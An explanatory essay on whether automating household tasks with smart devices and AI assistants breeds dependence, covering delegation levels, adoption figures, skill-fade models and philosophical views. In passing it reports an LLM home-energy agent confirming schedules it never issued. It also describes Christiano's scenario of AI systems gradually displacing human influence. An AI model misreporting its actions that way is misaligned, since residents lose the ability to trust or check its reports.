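# Does Automating Small Household Tasks Make People Dependent on AI?

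## What people hand over to devices at home, and what counts as dependence

Home automation means using devices to run household equipment, such as heating, lights, locks and appliances, without constant supervision. Timers and thermostats did this long before houses had internet connections. In a "smart home" the devices also connect to the internet and to each other, and residents control them from a phone or through a voice assistant. A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests, usually through a smart speaker or phone. People use these systems to time eggs, keep shopping lists, dim lamps, warm bedrooms and remember appointments. Amazon and Google are now replacing their older assistants, which needed fairly exact commands, with versions built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

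In each of these arrangements, a person delegates to a device or service a task or choice they would otherwise handle themselves. Almost all of these delegations are trivial individually, but the worry is that a household that hands over one small decision after another can become dependent on its devices without anyone having decided that it should. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how much the household has handed over and on what "dependent" means.

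### One thermostat, five levels of delegation

Engineers often grade automation by how much it leaves to the human. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) cites two common ten-level scales and one four-level scale for smart environments. Five levels are enough for a household, and a thermostat can work at any of them.

The simplest case is a direct command. A resident turns the thermostat dial, or tells a speaker to set the living room to 20 degrees. The speaker saves only a walk to the thermostat. The resident still decides when to change the temperature and what to set it to, and soon feels the result.

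With a schedule, the resident decides once, in advance, that the heating comes on at half past six and drops at nine, and the thermostat repeats this until someone changes it. According to Google's *Temperature schedules for the Nest thermostat*, a traditional programmable thermostat keeps to its fixed schedule even when nobody is home. The resident still chooses every setting, but nobody checks whether the settings suit that day before the heating comes on, and people see the schedule only if they open it.

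An if-then rule runs in response to events in the house. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) divides such rules into a trigger (an event), a condition (a test that must be met, such as the room being above 30°C) and an action (a command, such as opening the window). For example, when the last phone leaves the house, if it is a weekday, a heating rule might set the thermostat to 16°C. The resident writes the rule without knowing when it will run. Rules can also interfere with each other. If one rule opens a window, it changes the temperature that another rule reads, and the resident has to work out why the room is cold. Writing rules used to require searching through menus. In Google's *Gemini for Home*, a paying subscriber can create one by describing it in a sentence.

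When a device learns a household's pattern, the software proposes the settings. The current Nest Learning Thermostat infers a schedule from the adjustments people make, and can change a preset temperature, shift the time of a scheduled event or add a new one. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the owner can have these changes applied automatically with a notification, approve them one by one, or switch the feature off. If changes are applied automatically, the resident decides whether to object, provided they read the notification.

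Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed the first Nest thermostat. Nine thought it remembered their settings well enough, and eight thought it did not. One man had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter's visit, and the thermostat treated this as a daily habit. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. The sample was small, affluent and keen on gadgets, and the product has changed since, but the problem is a general one because an adjustment doesn't show why someone made it.

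Some effects of automation remain when an owner goes back down a level. Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule* explains that when an owner turns learning off, the existing schedule stays in place. Unless the owner edits it, the thermostat then follows a fixed timetable that no resident wrote.

The last level is an agent, an AI system that takes a goal, then chooses and carries out several steps towards it by itself. Suppose a family tells one to "keep us comfortable and the bill low". The family has set only the goal, so the agent has to decide what counts as comfortable, for whom, and how many pence a degree is worth. Giving instructions this way suits how people talk. *Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026) observes that conventional energy systems require schedules, set points and numerical weights, whereas residents think in terms of comfort and cost. But it also leaves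 the family without the numbers they could have used to check the result.

A similar agent exists for appliances. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, had five language models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger from plain-language requests, using electricity prices that change every half hour. In a simulated week, the three commercial models achieved 96.7 to 98.0% of the extra savings that the mathematically best schedule offers over a fixed off-peak timer. The models did worse when constraints were tight. Given a 06:30 deadline with no slack, two of the models stated the deadline correctly but then scheduled a start half an hour too late. When software had to extract the commands from free text, one model often confirmed a schedule without issuing a command.

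Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but at this level the resident still mostly sees the agent's own account of what it did, and that account can be right even when the action is wrong. Jonah and colleagues therefore want a separate program to check every schedule before anything switches on. An agent can also set up rules that keep running. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of household agents, includes a tool for creating timed and conditional automations, so a single vague request may produce several that nobody in the house has read.

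The seller partly decides what a resident gets to see. Schenck (2026), in *Google Home app will show estimated Nest Thermostat energy savings next month*, reported that Google would add savings estimates to its app in December. These are useful, but they come from the company that sells the thermostat. For errands outside the heating system, Amazon (2025) offers residents less to look at. It says its Alexa+ assistant will find a repairer for a broken oven, book the visit and report back, with "no need to supervise or intervene".

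### Use, reliance and dependence

People tend to confuse frequent use, reliance and dependence. Frequent use refers to how often someone uses a service, such as asking for a timer. A person relies on a service when they count on it and have stopped making other arrangements from day to day. They are dependent on it if doing without it would be much harder than it was before they adopted it.

By that definition, a household is dependent on a device only if it has become worse at managing without it than it was before, because it threw away the old equipment, forgot the skill, or rearranged other parts of life around the device. If a dishwasher breaks down and the household can go back to washing up as it did before it bought the machine, it has lost a benefit but was not dependent.

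In the simulated week that Jonah and colleagues studied, the household's electricity cost about £25 with an agent in charge, £51 with a fixed off-peak timer and £72 if every appliance started at once. If a family moved to half-hourly prices because it had an agent to manage them, its bill could double if the agent stopped working. The family would lose a convenience if it could return to an ordinary tariff within days, but it would be dependent if its contract ran for another year. The change of tariff would have done more to cause that dependence than the agent.

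Unexamined dependence is dependence whose total cost the person has not weighed since the arrangement began or last changed. A researcher could measure it by asking about each service:

- What would you lose if it stopped tomorrow, in money, time, comfort or access?
- What could you do instead, how soon, and at what price?
- When did you last compare the two?

The answers to the first two questions, compared with how the person managed before adoption, show whether there is dependence, and the date shows whether anyone has examined it. Researchers could check the answers by switching the service off for a week and observing what happens. They would have to define "much more" in advance, and any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

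The date also has to be later than the most recent change to the arrangement, and suppliers change arrangements without asking the owner. In late 2025, Parks Associates, an American market-research firm, noted that the garage-door company Chamberlain had blocked other companies' smart-home systems from working with its connected devices. An owner who had carefully considered using a connected garage door the year before would have to reconsider it.

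The word "total" also matters, because somebody can judge each purchase sensibly and never consider how inconvenient it would be to lose several devices at once. That can be worse than the separate inconveniences added together. The fallback for a voice assistant is often a phone app, and the fallback for the app is often the voice assistant, so both may stop working when the internet connection fails.

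Unexamined dependence is not necessarily foolish. Few people have ever reviewed their dependence on mains water, and they are right not to spend time on it. Unexamined dependence becomes a problem when the comparison would have surprised the person.

Dependence also has to be assessed for each person, not for the household as a whole. Yang and Newman studied Nest thermostats and found that eighteen of the nineteen people mainly in charge of them were men, usually the ones who had bought and installed the device. Other members of such households are passenger users, who live with automation that someone else chose and set up. The person who installed a system may be able to take it apart in ten minutes, while a passenger user in the same home cannot turn on the heating.

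Heavy use therefore need not be dependence. A cook who asks a speaker for ten timers a day could use the oven clock with little inconvenience if the speaker stopped working. Someone who uses a smart lock's app only a few times a year, when they go out without a key, can be more dependent. If they have given away their spare key because the app made it unnecessary, a flat battery or failed login leaves them locked out and paying for a locksmith. Leaving a spare key with a neighbour would end the dependence without changing how often they use the app.

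### What makes a task low-stakes

A task is low-stakes when a single error does little harm and someone notices it quickly and can undo it. A misheard egg timer meets all three conditions. Heating and cooling errors are usually minor and reversible, but they can go unnoticed. One participant in the Nest study discovered during the hottest week that the feature meant to reduce cooling in an empty house had not worked for several days. Each wasted hour of cooling cost little, and she could have corrected the problem by hand at any time if she had known about it.

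The loss from an undetected error is roughly its daily cost multiplied by the number of days until somebody notices. A rule that wastes 20p a day costs £1.40 if the resident spots it within a week and £73 if it runs for a year. So at each of the five levels, what the resident sees matters as much as what they decide.

Circumstances also affect the stakes. A wrong setting that makes a room stuffy on a spring evening can burst a pipe in a hard frost, and a cold bedroom matters more for a newborn than for a student. Stakes are about what happens when a service makes a mistake, while dependence is about what happens when it stops. The cook's timers are low-stakes and create no dependence, but the family on half-hourly prices may be dependent even if it hands over only low-stakes decisions about when to run the dishwasher.

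### How many homes have these devices

According to Parks Associates, 49% of US internet households owned at least one "core" smart-home device at the end of 2025, up four percentage points from a year earlier. The firm's more recent *The Intelligent Home* also gives 49%, and in August 2026 Parks Associates (2026) put the share at roughly half.

Parks Associates' *Smart Home Dashboard 2Q 2026* (2026) counts sixteen categories of device, including thermostats, locks, lights, plugs, cameras, video doorbells, leak detectors, robot vacuums and connected ovens. The count excludes smart speakers, according to Electronics360's *Smart device adoption grows but setup stumps 52% of users* (2025), although more than half of internet households own a smart speaker or display and people delegate many everyday tasks through them.

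The headline number is both too broad and too narrow to measure dependence. Much of the growth in 2025 came from video doorbells and cameras, which mostly show their owners what is happening and leave the decisions to them. Smart thermostats have barely spread. Parks Associates (2026) found them in 17% of US internet households this October, compared with 16% in early 2023, as reported in Parks Associates' *14th annual Smart Energy Summit focused on role of utilities*. Smart locks had reached about 11% by mid-2025, according to Parks Associates.

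The share of people who use connected devices depends on which devices are counted. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) reports that 70% of EU residents aged 16 to 74 used an internet-connected device in 2024, but this includes televisions, which 58% used. Only 14% used a connected system to manage energy at home.

Averages also hide the households where delegated tasks could accumulate. About 26 million US households own six or more devices, while 20 million own one or two. Among US device owners, 16% pay for a premium AI assistant, or about 8% of internet households. More surely have access to one, since Amazon includes Alexa+ in its Prime membership. These figures measure what people own, use or pay for, not how much decision-making they have handed over or whether they keep delegating once the novelty has gone.

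### Three views and four questions

One view is that dependence builds up through habit. Each time people delegate a task, delegating again gets easier and doing it the old way gets a little harder, so they become dependent without ever choosing to. Another view is that delegating household tasks is harmless or even freeing, because people have passed chores to machines for generations, found better uses for the time, and stopped using the machines that weren't worth keeping. A third view is that suppliers are responsible, because people depend on a service when the company has made it hard to leave. On this view, if leaving were easy, a household's own habits would pose little risk.

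These views divide on four questions. The first is whether people use home assistants more or less after adopting them. If use mostly fades, habits have little chance to form. The second is whether people stop noticing a task once it is automated, or forget how to do it. If so, losing a service could become more disruptive even if the supplier does nothing wrong. The third is whether small delegations lead to larger ones, so that a family that uses a voice timer is later more willing to give an agent its bank card. The fourth is whether household dependence is an early sign of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Those who blame habit will tend to think household dependence prepares people for that loss, while those who blame suppliers will want to know who controls the agents.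 Those who think the chores harmless see no obvious way that automating them would weaken people's political influence.

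## The view that small delegations add up to dependence

People who hold this view think that a person can make hundreds of sensible decisions to hand something over and end up in a position they would have refused if offered it all at once. They don't think that the timers or thermostats themselves are dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the ways AI could cause harm, uses the term "enfeeblement" for people losing abilities through "countless small decisions to delegate cognitive tasks to AI", each of them rational on its own.

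If every choice was rational, it is hard to see where the person went wrong. Proponents of this view usually answer that each choice changes the next one.

### One user's account of the loop

In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, described small delegations adding up in their own life. The writer was tired, asked a phone where to eat, went where it suggested and had a good meal. Later that week the writer tried to list the decisions they had made, but could not tell them apart from those they had only approved. The list included a choice between two suppliers' quotes and the wording of an email.

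The writer argues that a successful delegation makes the assistant seem more reliable and the person's own judgement seem less worth using. So the person delegates more and practises less, which makes the next delegation more attractive. On this account, good advice keeps the loop going because people don't notice their judgement weakening, whereas bad advice would annoy them into thinking for themselves.

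Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have argued for decades that the more reliable a system is, the less people practise the skills they would need if it failed. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents at work, traces this argument to Bainbridge's research in 1983 and describes the loss of skill as slow and largely invisible. However, its own findings come from sorting 8,356 risk scenarios into categories, not from observing people lose skills.

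The LessWrong writer admits that the argument rests only on personal observation and a speculative mechanism. They think there is about an 80% chance that successful delegation reinforces itself, because they see it happen in their own week, and about a 40% chance that it builds up into lasting disempowerment rather than ordinary, useful help. If lasting disempowerment can only happen through that self-reinforcement, the two estimates imply a 50% chance of it once the self-reinforcement has started. That seems high, because someone who observes themselves for a week can notice that they are approving more than they decide, but not that their judgement has got worse, still less that it will stay worse.

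### A small model of the loop

The following numerical model only illustrates what the loop requires, and nobody has fitted it to real households.

Suppose someone plans their household's meals and food budget every week, and gets it right nine weeks in ten. For a while they also have an assistant draft a plan each week, and compare it with their own. The model has three rules:

- After n successes and no failures, the person estimates the assistant's reliability at (n+1)/(n+2). This is a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea how good a thing is. It gives one half before any trial and two thirds after one success.
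- A skill the person doesn't use falls by 2% a week.
- The person delegates when the assistant's estimated reliability exceeds their own skill.

After eight good plans the estimate is 9/10, which only equals the person's own record. The ninth takes it to 10/11, or 91%, and they hand the job over. If the assistant goes on making good plans, the next year looks like this:

| Weeks since handing over | Assistant's estimated reliability | Person's own skill |
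|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 74% |
| 26 | 97% | 53% |
| 52 | 98% | 31% |

The person based the original decision on a margin of one percentage point. A year later the margin is 67 points. Fewer than eight of the extra points come from the assistant's better record, and the rest come from the person getting worse.

Fading skill also changes how the person responds to mistakes. If the assistant's first bad plan comes within two weeks of the handover, its estimated reliability drops below the person's skill and they take the job back. From the third week on, one bad plan is no longer enough to make them do so. Had their skill stayed at 90%, they would have taken the job back after a first bad plan at any time in the first nine weeks.

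In the model, a person who has used the assistant for a full year without losing skill would stop using it after six bad plans in a row. If their skill had faded, no number of bad plans would make them stop, because their ability falls faster than the assistant's reputation. This is absurd as a description of people, who would relearn, try another assistant or eat simpler meals for a while. The model also assumes that people know exactly how good they are, but someone who overrates their own cooking will go back to it sooner.

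Without the second rule, which makes skills decay, the person still delegates and trusts the assistant more each week, but can still plan meals as well as ever if the assistant disappears. They use it heavily without depending on it, so the loop produces dependence only where a skill decays.

That rules out many household tasks, such as working a light switch, which nobody forgets how to do. In this model nobody would hand the switch over, because their own success rate is 100% and (n+1)/(n+2) is always below that. People automate lights for convenience, which the model leaves out. Cooking and budgeting are different because they depend on practice and on knowledge that goes out of date, such as how long a joint takes to roast, what is in the cupboard, what eggs cost now and when the insurance renews. Heating falls in between, because turning a dial takes no practice but reprogramming a boiler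 timer after three years does.

### A fuller version, and what it assumes

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, worked out the mathematics of a similar loop. They track a person's skill, θ, and the share of tasks the person delegates, p, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

a is the AI's skill, Δ is how strongly a person's skill fades without use, and κ is how quickly the person changes their habits. In the top equation, a person's skill grows with the tasks they keep and shrinks with the tasks they delegate. In the bottom equation, people delegate more when their expected error is larger than the AI's.

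If the share of delegated tasks is fixed, skill settles at one level. If the share responds to results, a person settles at either full skill with no delegation or no skill with complete delegation, depending on where they start. With Δ set to 2, as in the paper's examples, a person whose skill and the AI's are both 0.5 moves towards complete delegation if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If both skills are 0.9, the threshold is about 5%. Better AI therefore makes complete delegation more likely, and it can lengthen the period in which delegating seems worthwhile. Beginners are the most at risk, which would matter for a teenager who has never cooked without an assistant.

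Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show the general pattern, not to predict how real people behave, and two of its assumptions make its results pessimistic. First, a person who never delegates eventually becomes perfect, so help from an imperfect AI has to look worse in the end. Many people, however, have managed a household budget for forty years without becoming perfect at it. Second, the main analysis lets an unused skill fall to zero. The more general equations include a minimum skill level, which would be close to 1 for using a light switch.

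Nobody has shown the whole loop at work in real people. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), which describes much the same loop, acknowledges that no study has tested all of it by following people over time. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, call irreversible decline caused by AI a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question. One link has better support. In the randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did worse unaided after having AI help.

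### Older versions of the worry

The worry is older than chatbots, and some versions of it do not need anyone's skills to fade.

In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, the philosopher Albert Borgmann (1984) recalls that a century earlier, keeping a house warm in Montana had required people to fell trees, split logs and light a fire every morning. The stove gave the household a centre and each member a job. Central heating supplies only the warmth. Borgmann calls the warmth the "commodity" and the equipment the "machinery", which "makes no demands on our skill, strength, or attention". His term for this split is the device paradigm.

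Because people care only about the commodity, a manufacturer can change the machinery completely without confusing anyone. Borgmann gives the example of quartz watches replacing spring-driven ones. The current change from older voice assistants to language models fits this pattern, because the egg timer still rings even though the software that interprets the request works quite differently.

Borgmann thinks the loss occurs even if the boiler never breaks down, because the family no longer does anything together to get warm. The family has probably become dependent too, since it has no stove, no woodpile and nobody who can lay a fire, but that is not his main complaint. His view is somewhat nostalgic, though he grants that people often found the work a burden, and in his own account the mother built the fire. In *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, he proposes accepting devices in some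 parts of life and making room in others for "focal" practices, which demand attention and skill. A family could, for example, automate the heating and go on cooking.

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner worries that people adopt technologies with little thought, which he calls "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. People ask whether a new device is convenient or more efficient than the last one, and find out later how it has changed their lives. He compares this to signing social contracts whose terms are "revealed only after the signing". Few people who bought early television sets meant to use them as babysitters, but that became one of their most common uses.

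This is close to unexamined dependence, but for a whole society. Winner accepts that anyone can turn off a television, but he thinks this is true only in a trivial sense, because colleagues and classmates will still be talking about what was on. Similarly, a parent who could easily do without a smartphone may still need one if the school sends its notices through an app. This kind of dependence doesn't require anyone to have forgotten how to do anything. Winner also thinks that people have real choices about technology but mostly fail to notice them, and he rejects the idea that it drives society along a fixed path.

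Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to raise someone's reported life satisfaction than to help them live a good life, and he expects the gap to widen as the systems improve. In the outcome he calls "going out with a whimper", human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is heading, and there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

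People in this story lose influence, even if their own thinking gets no worse, because something else reasons more effectively towards the wrong goals. The story describes what happens if alignment research fails, but Christiano wrote in the comments below the post that his median expectation at the time was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The LessWrong writer applies Christiano's argument to personal assistants, which companies train partly on whether people approve of the answers. Approval in the moment usually matches a person's long-term interests, but not always. For example, a heating agent scored on complaints would score very well in a house where everyone had given up complaining.

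Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, comes closest to describing the loop itself. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), he and Mazeika use "enfeeblement" to mean people handing so many important functions to machines that they lose their know-how and can no longer govern themselves. They compare it to the film WALL-E and list it among speculative hazards. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already included "human enfeeblement" among its types of risk, and proposed monitoring traits such as attention span, numeracy and working memory so that people would notice a widespread decline.

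Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, imagines a chief executive whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails and suggesting purchases, and eventually runs the inbox and spends money from the company's bank accounts. The executive checks its work carefully at first, but gives it less oversight and more autonomy as months pass without an error. In this example the checking fades, which could happen within weeks, long before the executive forgot how to write an email. Because the story is invented, it doesn't show how often people behave like this.

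These differences affect what evidence would count against the view. Evidence that people keep their skills after years of delegating would be a good answer to Hendrycks and Mazeika. It would not answer Borgmann, who was writing about what people do together, or Winner, who was writing about what they fail to consider. A study of users' abilities would also have little bearing on Christiano's argument, which is about the systems' goals.

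### Maps and calculators

The LessWrong writer raises, and mostly accepts, the objection that people have long relied on maps, calculators, doctors and friends who know about wine, apparently without much harm. Few people miss doing long division, and someone who stops agonising over dinner may have more energy for choices that matter.

Research on learning gives this view some support. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, notes that shifting mental effort onto an external aid "is not harmful per se". The harm comes when people offload the effort that would have built a skill the task was meant to teach. A pupil who has an assistant do their fractions loses practice that the exercise was meant to provide. The same concern doesn't apply to a parent who has an assistant add up the shopping, since the parent only needs the total.

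People who hold this view reply that a map or a calculator takes over one limited task and that its failures are obvious. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its owner still decides what to add up. Someone who misreads a map arrives in the wrong town and learns from the mistake. A general assistant can take over deciding what to do, which has no clear limit, and its weaker suggestions are seldom bad enough for people to learn from them. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) similarly distinguishes earlier tools, which supported separate mental functions, from generative AI, which also weighs alternatives and recommends actions.

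The claim that failures are visible is the weaker half of this reply. If someone presses the wrong key, a calculator shows the wrong answer with no sign of an error. The only protection is being able to estimate the answer, a skill that calculators let people neglect. Simple devices can also fail unnoticed, as with the Nest owner whose cooling feature had not worked for days. Not everyone agrees that navigation aids were harmless either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats GPS as having already weakened people's spatial reasoning.

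Whether people notice a failure depends more on the task than on the tool. If a voice assistant turns on the wrong lamp, everyone in the room can see the mistake. If it recommends a restaurant, the diner finds out whether the meal was good, but not whether a meal somewhere else nearby would have been better. A friend's advice about wine has the same drawback, but the friend is there a few times a year, while the assistant is available for every decision.

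The point about limited tasks is stronger, but it covers only some of what people delegate at home. A speaker that sets timers and switches off lamps does work as limited as a calculator's, even if the same speaker could advise on a mortgage. Residents still decide what they want when they use direct commands, schedules and if-then rules. An agent told to keep everyone comfortable makes part of that decision for them, as does an assistant that plans the meals or the budget. The reply holds up fairly well for that kind of delegation, but the objection seems right about lights and egg timers.

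Even for the harder cases, *Position: AI as Part of Self* attributes the problem to "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over evaluation without adopting new habits that keep them judging for themselves. The LessWrong writer tries to draft an answer to important questions before asking the assistant, but admits to not always managing it. A household could also decide in advance how much to delegate. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, fixing the share stops the slide, but people still lose some skill. With the same value of Δ as before, someone who always delegates one task in ten settles at a skill of about 0.82, and someone who delegates half settles at 0.33. Nobody has measured how fast meal-planning skill fades, so the real figures could be much better for a family that plans its own meals every other week.

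## The view that delegating household chores is harmless or freeing

People who take this view often agree that automating a task makes people think about it less, but they see that as the benefit. In 1911 the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances by adding to the operations "which we can perform without thinking about them". He compared thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher (2018) uses the remark to defend assistants, arguing that mental effort is limited and that they can take over trivial matters that would use some of it up. By this reasoning, someone who has never worked out how losing their devices would affect them may have been giving their attention to more important things.

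### Leaving small things unchecked

Christopher Sims set out the economic theory of rational inattention in 2003. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention* that people cannot process all the information available to them, so they weigh the value of a better decision against the mental effort of reaching it. People look harder when more is at stake or when they are less sure what they will find.

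Sallee (2013), in *Rational Inattention and Energy Efficiency*, applied the idea to cars and kitchen appliances. In his model, a shopper researches running costs only if the expected loss from skipping the research exceeds the effort of doing it. For appliances, that loss is usually small. Typical differences in lifetime energy cost between similar models were $21 for dishwashers and under $100 for almost everything except freezers. Energy labels help, but a buyer still has to guess how long the machine will last and what electricity will cost. Many sensible people would rather focus on other features, such as whether a dishwasher fits under the counter.

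The same calculation applies to automations already running. Suppose a household has 40, and each may have gone wrong unnoticed, at an average cost of £3 a year. Checking one takes £5 worth of somebody's time.

| What the household checks | Yearly loss avoided | Cost of checking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One automation | £3 | £5 | £2 worse off |
| All 40, on separate occasions | £120 | £200 | £80 worse off |
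| All 40 in one sitting | £120 | £30 | £90 better off |

No automation is worth checking alone, so a person who considers them one at a time will never check any and will lose £120 a year. Reviewing them together costs less than checking each separately, because most of the £5 cost of a single check goes on finding the app, logging in, and remembering how the rules work. The figures fit a starting cost of about £4.36 per review plus 64p for each automation, so a joint review would be worthwhile with as few as two. A review of all 40 would break even if it recovered a quarter of the losses.

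The example assumes that a check stays useful for one year, after which the seasons, the family or the software will have changed. If a correction lasted two years, even a single check would be worthwhile. Whatever the exact numbers, the argument's main weakness is that rational inattention justifies ignoring each delegation only if the household has to judge them one by one, and it usually doesn't have to.

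Sallee estimated that American car buyers who did not fully consider fuel costs lost an average of $89 to $291 each, or between $1.3 billion and $4.3 billion a year in total. Because these losses were spread across the country, no single buyer could recover the total by considering fuel costs more carefully. In a home, the same people bear all 40 losses and could deal with them in an afternoon.

Defenders of inattention can reasonably reply that a rational person would notice this and review the rules together. They might not need to inspect each one. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe investors who follow an index instead of every share price, and a household could similarly watch its monthly energy bill. The bill would reveal a heating rule that wastes money every day, but not the lack of a spare key, which costs nothing until the smart lock fails. The theory also predicts that people will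 prepare too little for rare events, such as the failure of a reliable service.

One experiment suggests that people don't ignore the right things. In *Do Consumers Acquire Information Optimally?*, La Nauze and Myers (2023) had 1,902 American adults choose between packs of more and less efficient light bulbs. The participants said what they would pay, or would need to be paid, to see how much electricity the bulbs used and how long they lasted. The researchers then estimated how much the information was worth to those who saw it from how it changed what they would pay for the bulbs. They also measured the effort of reading by asking what people would charge to study similar facts about obsolete bulbs.

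If people ignored only what wasn't worth knowing, those who offered more for information should have gained more from it. But the correlation between what people offered and what they gained was 0.04, close to zero. Some people paid for information that made no difference to them, and others turned down information that would have saved them money. However, Houde and Myers used a retailer's records in *Are Consumers Attentive to Local Energy Costs?* and found that appliance buyers do respond to local energy prices.

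Both studies looked at purchases, where people are already making a decision. A heating rule that has run unnoticed for a year doesn't prompt anyone to make one, so people may be worse at judging when to check it. The argument for inattention is still strong for a household with three timers and a lamp, but with 40 automations, the same argument favours reviewing them together occasionally.

### Depending on a device instead of a person

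For some people, the alternative to asking a smart speaker is asking another person. A sighted resident who asks it for the time avoids a glance at the clock, but a blind resident may avoid having to find someone to ask. Even if both come to rely on the speaker equally, the blind resident has gained much more independence.

Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues interviewed ten residents of an assisted-living community in a large American city for *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults* (2023). The residents were aged 70 to 86 and had used Amazon's Alexa for at least a year. All ten used it every day, and one gave it 15 to 20 commands a day. They asked for music, alarms, the weather and the day's menu. One man had it spell words while he did the crossword. A woman who had to spend her time lying down or asleep in a chair after injuring herself in a fall used it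 to play Frank Sinatra without getting up.

Some of the residents valued Alexa's company, especially while pandemic restrictions kept them in their rooms. One called it a friend who "listens better than our kids". Another thought that only human contact could help with loneliness.

A start-up installed and demonstrated these residents' speakers, and staff handed out a page of suggested commands every week. Even so, several residents wanted reminders but did not know how to set them. One was waiting to hear whether something on her back was cancerous, and wished Alexa could remind her to call the doctor on the right day. The residents therefore had help from staff in becoming less dependent on staff, and several still could not use one of the speaker's most useful features.

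There is also some evidence that the residents did not depend on the device. Two found the spoken schedule announcements annoying and went back to the printed schedule. But Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed only volunteers who had kept using Alexa, collected no systematic data on disability, and did not measure how often residents asked other people for help before or after they started using it. The study shows that a speaker can become a welcome part of an older person's day, but it is weaker evidence that the speaker replaced anyone's help.

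The case that delegating tasks helps disabled users is easy to make in principle, and organisations have acted on it. Trajkova and Martin-Hammond (2020), in *Alexa is a Toy*, studied a group of American retirement communities that had tried Amazon's Echo speakers partly because disabilities left 30% of members unable to connect with information, staff or other residents. Fifteen of the 38 participants reported a disability, most often a visual one, though most of the 38 made little or no lasting use of the speaker. Pradhan and colleagues, in earlier research that Trajkova and Martin-Hammond review, found that people with impaired vision used voice assistants for much the same things as everyone else. But the same request can be worth far more to them, because other ways of getting the answer are harder.

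Older people have mixed feelings about voice control. In another study from the same review, Portet and colleagues found that older people liked the idea of controlling a home by voice but feared it would make them more dependent. Vacher and colleagues found that they welcomed voice control in risky or complicated situations but otherwise preferred to work things by hand, which they thought was quicker. That division seems sensible, because someone who can still reach the light switch gets some practice at reaching it and can call for help by voice after a fall.

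The fear of dependence may also be right for reasons unrelated to physical ability. Suppose a man with a severe tremor used to have a carer visit each evening to close the curtains and turn down the heating, and he gets devices that do both. If they fail and the carer can come back the next day, he has lost a convenience and some privacy. If the council has meanwhile cancelled the visits because he no longer needed them, he is dependent on the devices, even though his abilities have not changed. He may still prefer this to waiting for a carer every night, and it would be odd for anyone else to tell him he shouldn't, but he needs a way to get the visits back quickly.

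### What earlier machines did to housework

Households in rich countries already depend on electricity, piped water and washing machines. Most would manage far worse without these than their great-grandparents did, but hardly anyone wants to go back to carrying water. If that dependence was worth accepting, it seems odd to start worrying about a voice-controlled lamp.

The best-known history of handing chores to machines, Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983), gives a less optimistic account. Cowan asks why American women with many appliances spent as much time on housework as women had in the early decades of the twentieth century. Part of her answer is that the machines mostly took over work that men, children and servants used to do. A washing machine could replace a hired laundress, for example, and leave the washing to the woman who owned the machine. Standards of cleanliness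 also rose, which gave her more washing to do.

Other estimates show American housework falling steeply over the century, to about 18 hours a week by 1975. The two findings may be compatible, since the average can fall as more women take paid jobs, even if a full-time housewife's week does not get shorter. In either case, a machine that saves an hour per load does not necessarily reduce the total time a person spends on housework.

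The history supports the optimists about lost skills. Households like those Borgmann described no longer have anyone who can lay a fire, and few people would call that a harm.

Rising standards are a bigger problem for the optimists. A family that washes one load of clothes a week by hand might buy a machine and soon be washing five, because everyone now expects a clean shirt every day. If the machine breaks, the family has to wash five loads by hand or put up with the embarrassment of wearing yesterday's shirts. It is worse off than before it bought the machine, even though everyone still remembers how to wash clothes by hand. A robot vacuum could have the same effect if a household that used to sweep on Saturdays gets used to clean floors every morning.

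This kind of dependence does not make the washing machine a bad purchase, but the machine may not free the person who did the laundry. The time a device saves may go to the person who did the chore, to someone else in the house, or into doing the chore more often. A smart home could easily become a hobby for the person who installs it, while the others in the house have to learn a new set of instructions.

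### Whether losing a skill matters

Danaher considers the objection that assistants weaken people's minds, which he takes mainly from Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage* (2014). Carr doubts that people who save mental effort on small things will spend it on large ones. He thinks they will lose the ability to make the effort.

Carr first cites the "generation effect", the finding that people remember things better if they had to work to produce them. In an experiment by van Nimwegen and colleagues, people solved a puzzle about getting missionaries across a river without cannibals eating them. One group's software showed which moves the rules allowed. This group was faster at first, but the group without help later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better after eight months.

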